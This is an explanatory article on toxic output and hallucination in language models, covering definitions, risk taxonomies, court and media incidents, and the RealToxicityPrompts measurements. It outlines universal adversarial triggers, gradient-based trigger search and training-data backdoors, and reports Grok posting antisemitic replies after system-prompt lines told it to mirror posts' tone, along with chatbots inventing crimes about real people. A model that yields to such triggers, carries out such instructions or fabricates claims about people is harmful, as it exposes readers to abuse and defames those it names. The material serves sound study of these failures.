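# Toxic and Hallucinated Outputs of Language Models, and the Adversarial Triggers That Provoke Them

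## What are toxic outputs, hallucinations and adversarial triggers?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write prose or code. Models sometimes write abusive text, which researchers call toxic output, or state a falsehood as fact, which is usually called hallucination. Both happen in ordinary use. An attacker may also try to provoke them, for example with an adversarial trigger, which is a short piece of text, often gibberish, that pushes a model towards a bad output when added to an input.

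### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text, and that sum does not depend on whether a sentence is true or decent.

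The program writes a reply by computing a probability for each possible next token, drawing one at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The *Scientific American* opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* explains temperature, the setting that controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 about 47, 33 and 19%. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a harmless reply on one run and a bad one on the next, so researchers have to sample many replies to estimate a failure rate.

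A model that has only been pretrained tends to continue an insulting passage with more insults, because such passages usually continue that way. Developers therefore train it further, using judgments from people, or from other models used in their place, to make the preferred kinds of reply more probable. The part of this training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful text is called safety training. It changes probabilities within the same network, and even a reply it has made very unlikely usually remains possible.

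### Toxic output

Much of the research on toxicity relies on Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to score online comments so that moderators could review them faster. Under the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. The service gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and researchers count toxic outputs by picking a threshold and counting the texts that score above it. A text called "toxic" in a published result is therefore usually one that scored above the threshold, even if the classifier scored it wrongly.

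Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Abuse directed at a referee, for example, is toxic but not hate speech. Hateful sentences can also be calm and polite.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the tool and counted 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The tool's definition of toxicity will outlast the service. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses language models as raters and gives them a scale with nearly the same wording.

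That definition combines a comment's tone with its effect, which depends on the reader. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that toxicity drives readers away. They also found that the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while the instructions to the human raters whose labels trained the classifier required only one of the two.

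Judgments of toxicity vary with the rater's background and beliefs. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57).

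Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, compared how members of a targeted group and outsiders rated 6,822 posts. The two groups disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. *ModelCitizens* asked raters whether a post would be toxic *to the target group*, so outsiders were guessing at other people's reactions. Kumar and colleagues asked a different question, which may explain why their finding looks like the reverse. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. Placing a post inside an invented conversation also changed some labels, from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and mostly from toxic to harmless for the remaining groups. A toxicity rate therefore depends on an assumed audience, even when the study reporting it names none.

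### Hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. A garbled string of letters is an error, but it doesn't count as a hallucination because it would mislead nobody. A reply of "I don't know" is an abstention rather than a hallucination, even when the answer was easy to find.

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or a source the user supplied. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the source document places it in Paris. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the world or the training data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered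 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Older papers use "hallucination" a little differently. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), machine translation researchers first used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Summarisation researchers then extended it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support. They called a statement an extrinsic hallucination if a reader could not verify it from the source, so even a correct fact would count if the model had added it. Chatbots often answer questions without a source document, and the word's meaning has moved closer to falsehood.

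*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) still separates hallucination from factual error, defining hallucination as inconsistency with the input or the training data. In one example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris Games, about the latest Summer Olympics. If it answers Tokyo, the answer is false but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination, though the plainer definition does. In another example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, where the Games really took place, it contradicts the document, so *HalluLens* counts the answer as an intrinsic hallucination. Under the plainer definition, it is a hallucination only if the reader takes "Paris" as a claim about what the document says.

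Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis covers both senses as long as the training data contain no errors, because then nothing in the data supports a false statement. Real training data contain errors and go out of date, so a statement can meet one definition but not the other. The choice of definition also affects published results. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in results across benchmarks partly reflect different definitions.

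Hallucination also differs from lying. A liar believes a statement is false and means to deceive, and an invented birthday isn't evidence of either. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, separates several causes that can produce the same false sentence. Some wrong answers are arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, even under identical instructions. Other wrong answers are stable because the model learned a common misconception from its training data. The paper distinguishes both from cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. In practice, asking the same question again exposes arbitrary answers but not stable ones.

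Misinformation that a user spreads is a separate problem from hallucination. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), suggests classifying a model's own false statements as malfunction and campaigns of false content as human misuse. A model that writes a fake news story on request has done as instructed. The two problems overlap when a person believes a hallucination and passes it on, as a lawyer did in 2023 with a legal brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

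### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" was originally a positive term in AI. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) trace an early use to computer vision around 2000, where it meant adding plausible pixels to sharpen a blurred image. They reviewed fourteen databases and found 333 records that define the word for language models, but no agreed definition.

The main objection to the word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a perception without a stimulus, because a language model perceives nothing. Some psychiatrists add that the metaphor stigmatises people with schizophrenia by tying their symptom to a software fault. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, propose "confabulation", the clinical term for supplying false details without recognising them as false, as some patients with brain injury or dementia do.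 NIST adopted that word, but it also names a symptom, so the same complaint about stigma applies. It also has a second, narrower meaning, since the *Nature* paper uses it only for arbitrary wrong answers.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) take their term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who described a bullshitter as someone indifferent to whether a statement is true. They argue that lying and hallucinating both involve some concern with the truth, which a program built to produce human-like text lacks. They distinguish soft bullshit, which is speech or text produced without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also tries to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. They are confident that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. They suggest more tentatively that it is hard bullshit, since that depends on whether one can ascribe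 intentions to a program.

This is somewhat persuasive as an account of how the text is produced, but "bullshit" is a poor name for a failure because, as the *Scientific American* article explains, the same view implies that the model is bullshitting even when its statements are true. Anyone counting errors would still need another word for the false statements. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* extends the complaint to all the rival terms, arguing that each presupposes a mind that perceives, believes or intends.

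"Hallucination" has remained the common term, partly because of timing. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within about a year, "hallucinate" was the word of the year for 2023. Smith and colleagues concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative. Some in psychiatry still argue for "confabulation", for instance in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, while Kalai and colleagues keep "hallucination" but note that it differs from the human experience.

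### Adversarial examples and universal triggers

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels a text as positive or negative. Suppose one labels the film review "a warm and funny family drama" as positive. Someone then replaces "funny" with a rarer synonym, and the label flips to negative, although a human would still read the review as positive. The altered review is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model err.

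That substitution works on one review. A universal trigger is a single fixed sequence of tokens meant to work on any input it is added to. If an attacker puts the same few unrelated words in front of 100 positive reviews and the classifier then labels 80 of them negative, the attack success rate is 80%. The same idea applies to models that write text, but there the attacker aims for a kind of output, such as insults, so measuring success requires a stated test for whether a reply counts.

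An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. Gradients indicate which replacement token is likely to push the classifier furthest towards "negative", so the attacker does not have to try tokens at random. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's replies. One option is to build the trigger on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the closed one. If it works there too, the attack has transferred.

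Papers use these terms differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "adversarial attacks" to cover cases where a prompt contains an invented detail and the model elaborates on it. Such a prompt misleads through its meaning and concerns one topic, whereas a universal trigger can be meaningless and has to work across inputs its maker has never seen.

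### Recognising each failure

A reader can recognise toxic text from the text itself and the conversation around it, without looking anything up, though people will disagree about borderline cases. A hallucination can look exactly like a correct answer. Only a record of the birth, for example, can settle whether "15 June" is the right birthday. Intrinsic errors are easier to check because a reader or a program can compare the output with the source. In other cases, repeated sampling can expose some errors. A person who sees all three of the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 produced can infer that at least two are wrong, but not whether the third is right.

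This difference affects what an attacker can automate. A toxicity classifier can score any reply to any prompt, however crudely, so a search program can use its scores to compare candidate triggers. To score false statements automatically, the attacker needs the correct answer to every question or a source to check each reply against.

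## How did these outputs come to be documented as risks, and what harm is on record?

Researchers listed toxic and false output among the risks of language models before ChatGPT existed, when most of the evidence came from tests. Since then, courts, journalists and the companies themselves have documented cases from everyday use, almost none of which involved an attacker.

### The 2021 taxonomy

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, contains one of the most cited lists of risks. It sorts 21 risks into six areas. The first covers toxic language, stereotypes, norms that exclude people, and worse performance for some languages and groups. The second covers true information that does harm, such as a leaked address. The third covers misinformation, meaning false statements by the model itself. The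 other three cover malicious uses, harms from treating a chatbot as a person, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment.

What people now call hallucination falls under misinformation, although the word "hallucination" is not among the 21 names. Misinformation has three entries: false or misleading information in general, material harm from it (for instance in medicine or law), and advice that leads users into unethical or illegal acts. Disinformation campaigns are under malicious uses because a person intends the deception.

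Weidinger and colleagues trace toxic output to the abuse in the training text, which models learn to imitate. They attribute false statements partly to the errors, lies, novels and jokes in that text, since the models of the time did not reliably keep fiction out of factual answers. Removing every false sentence would not be enough, because a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may also assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". True and false sentences can also look alike, as "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" do. Some sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true at one time and false at another. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that larger models would not fully solve the problem.

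They also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the better one. Suppose each model gives 1,000 answers. The worse model makes 500 errors, and if wary users catch 99% of them, 5 go unnoticed. The better model makes 10 errors, and if trusting users catch only 20% of them, 8 go unnoticed. The result depends on how careless people become, since only 4 would go unnoticed if users of the better model caught 60% of its errors.

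Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They marked toxic language and all three misinformation risks as observed, but the strength of the evidence varied. Their example of material harm from false information was a medical chatbot built on the language model GPT-3. It endorsed suicide when doctors tested it with a fictitious patient, but nobody was hurt. They supported the toxicity risk with experiments in which harmless prompts led to toxic text, and with a public incident involving an older kind of system, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, which posted hate speech and denied the Holocaust before Microsoft took it down and apologised. The evidence on private data was stronger. The chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class action against its developer.

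### How later catalogues reused it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) turned the taxonomy into a test in *Do-Not-Answer*. They kept five of the six areas, dropping the one on jobs, access and the environment, and divided them into twelve types of harm. GPT-4 then wrote questions for each type. This produced 939 questions that they believed a responsible model should not simply answer, including 53 about toxic language and 155 about misinformation. They asked six models all of the questions and judged the 5,634 replies. Llama 2 was the best at not following risky instructions, and ChatGLM2 was the worst.

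*Do-Not-Answer* has nearly the same headings as the 2021 taxonomy but measures something different. Weidinger and colleagues illustrated toxicity with a user who asks what to do tomorrow and gets slurs in reply. The toxicity questions in *Do-Not-Answer* are hostile, so they test whether a model goes along with a hostile user. Many of the misinformation questions ask for medical, legal or financial advice. Wang and colleagues count a reply as harmless if the model declines, disputes the premise or gives general advice with suitable disclaimers. A model that refused all 939 questions would therefore get a perfect score, even though it might still invent facts, such as a person's birthday, when answering other questions.

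In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks into a database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. To sort the risks, they started with a 2022 version of Weidinger's taxonomy and revised its categories until the relevant risks fit. They ended up with seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Toxicity became "exposure to toxic content", a category that covers extremism, pornography and encouragement to do harm as well as rude or abusive text. A system's inadvertent false statements come under "false or misleading information", while deliberate disinformation comes under misuse.

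A risk that appears in many of the 74 documents is not necessarily common or serious. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture how likely or severe each risk is. The documents are also not independent, since people writing new lists read the old ones and sometimes reuse their headings, as Wang and colleagues did. The repository is good evidence of what people worry about. It also shows how incomplete any one list is, because the average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains.

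NIST's 2024 guidance lists twelve risks, including confabulation, its term for hallucination. Another, "dangerous, violent, or hateful content", covers hateful text along with incitement and encouragement of self-harm.

Five kinds of harmful output recur across these catalogues, and researchers look for each in a different way.

| Output | Harm | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Offence, distress, incitement to violence | Classifier scores for many sampled texts |
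| Stereotyping | Demeaning portrayals, unfair decisions about jobs or credit | Patterns across many outputs |
| Hallucination | False beliefs, bad medical or legal decisions | Questions with known answers, court records |
| Private data | Exposure, harassment, identity theft | Searches of outputs for text copied from the training data |
| Dangerous instructions | Crime, injury, cyberattacks | The share of harmful requests that a model fulfils |

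Detecting stereotyping requires many outputs because a single one may look innocent. One fantasy story with a male villain is unremarkable, for example, but a model that never writes a female villain is biased. In one test that Weidinger and colleagues cite, GPT-3 completed analogies about Muslims with a reference to terrorism in 23% of cases.

### Where attacks and triggers fit

None of the 21 risks in the 2021 taxonomy is an attack on the model. Its "malicious uses" category covers people who use a model to harm others, for instance by writing scam emails. When Slattery and colleagues sorted their collection of risks, attacks on AI systems were among the most common that did not fit, so they added a subdomain for them under privacy and security. They also added a subdomain for systems that fail to perform reliably when conditions vary.

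Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, also list toxicity, hallucination and vulnerability to attacks separately. They write that well-crafted adversarial prompts can make a model give harmful replies, and that models may produce untruthful and toxic text even without an attack. A trigger experiment directly supports only the first claim, so support for the second has to come from ordinary prompts.

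Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them and whether the outcome was intended. An insult that an attacker obtains with a trigger would count as human-caused and intentional, while the same insult in reply to a harmless question would count as AI-caused and unintentional. A toxicity classifier would give both the same score.

Cui and colleagues use "trigger" in another sense, for a word or phrase that an attacker plants in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves whenever the phrase appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The maker of a universal trigger instead searches for a sequence that already works on the finished model, without changing the training data.

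### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. xAI temporarily took it offline.

xAI later apologised and published an explanation. According to the statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July xAI changed some of the code between X and the model. The change was active for 16 hours and brought back old code that made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) also quotes xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the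 underlying language model.

xAI's engineers ran experiments on Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible, including ablations, which are tests that remove one part at a time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced their findings. One line told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

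This explanation fits how language models work. The model continues a text that includes both the chatbot's instructions and the post it is answering. If the post is extremist and the instructions are to match its tone, an extremist continuation becomes more likely.

The claim that the model itself was not involved is less convincing. The model's weights determined how it responded to the instructions, and a model with stronger safety training might have refused to match the tone. The account also comes from the company that made the mistake.

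Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that on the Sunday before the posts, xAI had told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Two months earlier, according to PolitiFact, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted and had posted Holocaust denial. PolitiFact attributes the repeated problems to Grok's training material as well as its instructions.

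xAI's explanation names no attacker. Some users may have been baiting the bot, since their posts were part of its input, but xAI's own instructions made it follow them. By the classification of Slattery and colleagues, a human decision caused the posts unintentionally. The harm is hard to size. The posts were public and xAI acknowledged that many people had experienced them, but a list of offensive posts gives no failure rate unless one also knows how many replies Grok wrote in those 16 hours.

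### False statements about fares and people

In one of the best-known rulings on a chatbot's false statement, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for what the chatbot on its website had told a passenger. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how the passenger asked about special discounts and the chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the money back after flying. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

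The passenger was a customer asking an ordinary question, but it is less clear whether his case counts as hallucination. Li and colleagues note that the exchange took place before ChatGPT became popular, when many customer-service chatbots still gave scripted answers. The ruling matters for who pays when a chatbot is wrong, but it is weak evidence about language models.

Two other cases in *Beyond Accuracy* clearly involve a language model. A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it invented a story that he had murdered his children. ChatGPT also included an American law professor in a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone, and cited a *Washington Post* report that did not exist. A request for such a list pushes a model to supply names, but a person can make it in good faith. Each reply harmed the person it named, and a stranger reading it could not easily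 have told that it was false.

Sometimes the system repeats a false statement from a source it has found. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?* uses this example to argue that AI errors are a distinct form of misinformation, since no one involved intends to deceive. Whoever wrote the joke was not attacking Google either. Comparing the summary with its source would not have exposed the error, because the source contained the same claim.

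### Invented citations in court

Court decisions are the largest body of records on hallucination. Judges have to check citations, and they often publish what they find. *AI Hallucination Cases*, French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions, gives a full account of *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous.

Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim. Mata's lawyers had only a limited subscription to a legal research service, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations from them. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

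In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them mainly because they persisted after the cases were challenged instead of correcting the record. ChatGPT had made up the cases during ordinary research, and the lawyers carelessly included them in a court filing. A month earlier, an appeal court in Western Australia had found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with the help of an AI program.

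The count has since grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The database held 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, the latter figure according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an *ABA Journal* interview with Charlotin.

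Robert also reports that the quarterly numbers are falling. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, and he also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may come from delay in finding cases. The four quarterly figures cover 1,390 of the 2,334 cases. If they go by decision date, the other 944 cases were decided before 2026, yet the total at the end of December 2025 was only 712. Charlotin would then have found more than 200 older decisions during 2026, and the counts for the latest quarters would probably grow in the same way.

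The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, as saying in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A false quotation from a real case is harder to detect than an invented case because someone has to read the case, not just look it up.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a count of UK cases involving false or AI-hallucinated citations. It rose from 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 on 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The count includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, and some of the 24 additions may be older decisions.

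In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor for Britain's Crown Prosecution Service had cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". *The Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have chosen to consult a chatbot, and again nobody was trying to make the system fail.

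These totals can't be converted to rates because nobody knows how many court filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin's 376 cases would be about 4 in every 10,000 such filings if there were one million in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 in every 100,000 if there were ten million. The count can also rise while models improve, because more people are using them.

Even a correct rate per filing would not measure how often models hallucinate, because lawyers may catch many false citations before they file, and one filing may draw on dozens of model replies.

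The count of cases is also incomplete. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the count omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that never led to a written decision. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society who studied a sample of the American cases left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.

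Uneven access to court records also distorts the count. The software company Vaquill AI found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026 (68%) came from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that American court records are easier to get, so the high share does not show that American lawyers are more careless.

Attacks would rarely appear in incident records like these, because when someone uses a trigger to get abuse out of a chatbot in private, there is usually no victim to complain and no reason for the user to report it. The shortage of attackers in the records is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, but it is better evidence that the failures do harm without an attacker.

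### Invented references in medical research

Medical journals have a similar problem. Fortune (2026) describes a study by Topaz of hallucinations in biomedical research, and reports that experts are no less likely than other people to be fooled. Publishers told Nature that they are seeing more fabricated and inaccurate citations in submitted manuscripts. As in court, the likely cause is that someone asks a model for help with a text and does not check the references. An invented reference does not injure a patient directly, but a doctor or a later author may rely on a finding that nobody made.

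Researchers made citation errors long before chatbots, so a count of bad citations needs a baseline from earlier years. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Nature that the older errors tended to be misspelt names, wrong years or wrong titles, and that citations sometimes misdescribed what a paper contained. References with these errors usually still point to a real paper. A reference to a paper that never existed is stronger evidence that a language model was used, though a person can also invent one.

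## How often do models write toxic text when nobody attacks them, and why?

Models without safety training write toxic text fairly often, even when the user's text is inoffensive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had five such models continue harmless sentence openings, 25 times each. About half the openings led to at least one toxic continuation. Models with safety training do much better in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that about one reply in 2,100 breaks the company's harassment policy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts openings that produced any toxic text in 25 tries and the second counts individual replies.

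### The 2020 experiment

Gehman and colleagues wanted prompts that people had really written, so they used the OpenWebText Corpus, about 8 million English web pages that Reddit users had linked to in reasonably popular posts. They split the pages into sentences and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective API. Toxic sentences are rare online, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The researchers instead drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0 to 1 scale, 100,000 in all. They used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt.

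They also scored the halves separately and counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. By that test, 21,744 prompts were toxic and 77,272 were not.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a model called CTRL, whose input starts with a label for the kind of text to imitate. Gehman and colleagues ran CTRL with two labels, one for web pages and one for Wikipedia. For each prompt, each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scored the continuations without the prompt.

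The experiment had two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. If there were only two prompts, and their worst continuations scored 0.9 (toxic) and 0.3 (not toxic), the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.6 and the toxicity probability would be 0.5.

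| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web mode | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Model size made little difference. GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many weights as the version of GPT-2 tested, but their results were nearly the same. OpenAI had designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's.

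The models also produced toxic text without a prompt. Given only the marker that begins a text, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.33 over 25 passages.

Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led each of the five models to write at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher. Many of those prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". None of the prompts was designed to provoke toxic text, unlike the universal triggers that other researchers had found for GPT-2 a year earlier.

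### The rate for a single continuation

A user normally sees one continuation rather than 25. If every non-toxic prompt gave GPT-2 the same chance p of a toxic continuation, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − (1 − p)^25. Setting this equal to 0.48 gives a p of about 2.6%. The same calculation for toxic prompts, with 0.88, gives about 8.1%.

Prompts differ in their rates, so 2.6% is a lower bound on the average rate. When a prompt's rate is already high, at least one of its 25 continuations is almost certain to be toxic, so raising the rate further increases the average but hardly changes the toxicity probability. For example, suppose 60% of prompts have a rate of 1% and the other 40% have a rate of 7.7%. The toxicity probability is again 0.48, but the average rate is 3.7%. In the extreme case, 48% of prompts always lead to toxic text and the rest never do, so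 the average rate is 48%. The bound holds because 1 − (1 − p)^25 is a concave function of p, so its average over prompts can't exceed its value at the average p.

Many of the non-toxic prompts also came from sentences that were toxic as a whole. Half of the 100,000 full sentences scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, but only 21,744 of the openings did, so at least 27,000 of the 77,272 non-toxic openings, more than a third, must have come from that toxic half. A model that predicts web text well should sometimes continue such an opening with abuse, because the original writer did. Openings from a random sample of harmless web sentences would probably have given a figure below 0.48.

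GPT-2's result without a prompt may be a better guide to how often it writes toxic text in general. Every passage starts from the same point, so the prompts don't vary and the formula gives the actual rate, about 1.6% per passage.

### Toxicity in the training text

Gehman and colleagues trace the problem to the models' training data. They scored GPT-2's training corpus, about 8 million web pages that OpenAI had found through Reddit links, and classed 4.3% of the documents, or roughly 340,000, as toxic. OpenAI had tried to exclude offensive material with a blocklist, yet the share was about twice the 2.1% in the OpenWebText Corpus, an open imitation of the same collection.

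The two corpora overlap, so the researchers could look up where some of GPT-2's documents came from. At least 40,000 had appeared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 on WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. Among documents from news sites with a known reliability rating, at least 12% came from sites of low or mixed reliability. In OpenWebText, the less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic pages.

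GPT-1, which had the highest rates, was trained on about 7,000 books. In a sample of 100,000 sentences from those books, 9.1% were toxic. This fits the explanation, although the percentage of toxic sentences is not directly comparable with the percentage of toxic documents.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the most toxic OpenWebText documents. Its toxicity probability rose from 0.33 to 0.93 without a prompt, and from 0.48 to 0.77 after non-toxic prompts. Further training on the least toxic documents lowered both figures. The training text therefore affects how toxic a model is, and a rate of 1.6% per passage is about what one might expect from a model that imitates the web fairly closely.

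The results for CTRL's Wikipedia mode are harder to explain this way. Without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was well below that of the other models, as expected of encyclopedic text. After non-toxic prompts, however, its toxicity probability was 0.44, compared with 0.50 in web mode. Gehman and colleagues found this surprising for a model "trained on just Wikipedia", and concluded that the prompt can heavily influence toxicity whatever the training data.

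Their appendix suggests a simpler explanation, because it describes CTRL as a single model trained on Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, with a label in front of each document. The Wikipedia label makes encyclopedic text more likely, but the model has still learned from the web pages. When half a sentence from a web page follows the label, the half-sentence seems to influence the output more than the label does. CTRL may even have seen some of the test sentences in full during training, since the prompts came from OpenWebText. The experiment therefore shows that a style label is a weak safeguard, but it can't show how a model trained only on Wikipedia would behave.

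### How reliable the scores are

All of these rates depend on Perspective API. To check it, three of the researchers rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. Their judgments agreed with the classifier's 88% of the time on the web documents and 80% on GPT-2's text. With samples this small, the 8-point gap could be chance, but the correlation between their ratings and the classifier's scores was also lower for GPT-2's text, at 0.65 compared with 0.83. The classifier was trained on comments from news sites and Wikipedia, so it may have been less accurate on GPT-2's odd prose.

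Scoring a model by the worst of 25 continuations magnifies the classifier's false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 22%.

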